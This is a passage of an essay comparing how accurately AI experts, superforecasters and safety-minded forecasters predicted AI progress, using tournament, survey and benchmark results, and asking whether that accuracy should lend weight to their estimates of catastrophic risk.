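The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and disease. They discussed their forecasts in teams, and the institute offered money for accuracy and for persuading others. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

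| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, but these experts don't represent capabilities researchers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted the full report's finding that 42% of experts across all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another reader noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

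By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had reached their deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the progress AI actually made on four tests.

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
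| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If forecasters were unbiased, the probabilities they gave to progress at least as fast as what occurred should average about 50% over many questions. Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. However, all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones.

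Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the questions about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Experts also expected machines to capture nearly twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. Specialists may tend to expect more of their own technology than outsiders do. If so, the AI experts were more accurate partly because AI happened to advance quickly.

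Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Most individuals in either group would have been at least as accurate if they had assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the first ESPAI, had cited a similar result as a caution, from a long study in which political experts predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation.

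The institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

These results don't rule out a modest relationship. With about 150 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.16 either way. Short-term scores also depend partly on luck, which hides real relationships. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, and the true correlation between that skill and risk estimates was 0.3. The correlation with the scores would then be about

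$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.15$$

and the institute could easily have missed it.

One result from the tournament does support lower estimates. For forecasts beyond 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the best-scoring fifth had a median forecast of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But that fifth was only five people, and nobody knows whether people who are better at predicting colleagues' opinions are also better at predicting distant events.

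A reader of the announcement offered some evidence in the other direction. The forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus had both done especially well in a separate yearly contest, and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was very small, and that he might have noticed the pattern because his own estimate was high too.

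Short-term questions may be a poor way to choose between worried and unworried forecasters, because the two groups often give similar answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants who argued most strongly for AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. If two people both gave a test result a 20% chance, seeing that result can't show which of them is right about 2100.

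The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, whereas if he doesn't, which both groups thought far more likely, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

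### Machine-learning authors and expert panels

ESPAI has a longer record, but its forecasts are hard to score. In 2016, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to write a good high-school history essay by 2026. ChatGPT and its successors could arguably do this by 2023, about three years earlier than forecast.

Other forecasts from 2016 look too early. Grace and colleagues report that, of 18 tasks from that survey, later respondents gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. They also gave later dates for automating the work of surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople. But these comparisons show how opinions changed, not when AI managed the tasks, and the questions may have caused some of the shift to later dates. The team kept asking about every task from 2016, including any it thought AI could already do, and asked how far in the future each one lay, so a respondent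 in 2022 had no good way to answer that AI had managed a task in 2019.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the mid-2022 round, held months before ChatGPT's release, as a case in which experts underestimated AI. It also describes a 2021 contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They did so again in his next contest, even after seeing the results of the first.

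Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release, the forecast dates for the 32 tasks in both rounds moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Forecasts of human-level AI seem to depend on much more than forecasts of particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a pop song, so a good record on those tasks may be weak evidence of accuracy about human-level AI.

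In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict the best score that AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

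The benchmark's problems change over time, so the same model might score lower on a later set. The 14% forecast will still be too low, because the institute will count the best score, which is now at least 33%. But the changing problems make the result weaker evidence about how capable AI had become. A commenter noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If those 15 were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% range for the model's true success rate would run from about 15%, barely above the median expert's forecast, to 58%.

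### Forecasters close to the safety field

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, published the forecast "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it remarkably accurate, with a few exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected AI-generated propaganda to matter more than it has.

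That is an impressive record, but the person praising it is a co-author of *AI 2027*. People also remember Kokotajlo's forecast because it did well. If a hundred people wrote such forecasts and each had a 5% chance of being mostly right by luck, about five would appear to be skilled forecasters.

*AI 2027* is a better test because the AI Futures Project published many numerical predictions in it and later graded them. In the scenario, AI advances from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or a little under eight months' worth in a year. It judges most of the non-numerical predictions to have been on pace.

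The 65% is an average of the averages for each category of prediction, such as computing power and revenue. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The authors prefer the lower figure because they consider computing power less informative about the speed of AI progress.

Their largest errors were about programming. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the increase they expected. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

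Two of the grades depended on mistakes in the original work. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace on the published graph, but that graph contained an error, and growth almost exactly matched a corrected version. The forecasters had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. They lowered that estimate because a later randomised trial by METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The lower starting point made progress during the year look worse against the original forecast.

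In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading. The 65% is a self-assessment from early 2026, and a new grading might be higher.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's own dates were later, and other safety researchers' dates vary too, so the scenario isn't the forecast of the safety field as a whole.

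Epoch AI reports that 421 people, mostly with short timelines, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest. Three-quarters of them put the chance that HLMI would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome above 10%, so they were much more worried than machine-learning authors. Some of their forecasts were too high and others too low.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
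|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts' score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

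Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

These worried forecasters seem to have predicted benchmarks better than LEAP's experts or the tournament's participants. But they answered different questions, which covered only one year, and most of them found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. To learn whether more worried forecasters tend to be more accurate, someone would have to ask worried and less worried forecasters the same questions at the same time.

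### From fast progress to catastrophe

Even if worried people proved better at predicting AI progress, their risk estimates would deserve more weight only if people disagreed about risk because they disagreed about progress. The Persuasion Tournament suggests that most of the disagreement about risk has other causes.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. Among the people who answered this later survey, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters, and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. The ratio between the groups therefore shrank only from

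$$\frac{2\%}{0.225\%} \approx 9 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{6\%}{1\%} = 6$$

So even if superforecasters accepted that AGI was coming by 2070, they would consider extinction far less likely than the AI experts did. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project likewise expected very capable AI this century but thought the risk was very low.

Early AGI would raise the risk estimate more for a researcher who considers catastrophe unlikely mainly because they expect AGI to arrive late. For example, a researcher who sees a 10% chance of AGI this century, and a 20% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, puts the overall risk at 2%. If AGI arrived next year and nothing else changed, that estimate would rise to 20%.

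For anyone else, the argument from fast progress to catastrophe needs several more premises. High benchmark scores would have to lead to AI that can act effectively in the world. RE-Bench, for example, uses tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research involves enormous programs and many jobs at once. Alignment methods would also have to fail on such systems, and people would have to miss the failure or be unable to correct it in time. Someone who predicts test scores well may still have poor judgement about governments.

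Fast progress also fits the expectations of many people who aren't worried, including investors who expect it to make them rich, so predicting it correctly doesn't prove that someone is right about everything else. Similarly, the slow progress on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show that *AI 2027* is wrong about the danger, although a slower pace would leave more time to deal with it.

Forecasts about dangerous abilities and how people respond to them would be more relevant, but few can be checked yet. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The AI Digest's respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from "medium" to "high" during 2025. It did, so these forecasters, most of whom were worried about AI, had underestimated that danger, at least as the company measured it.
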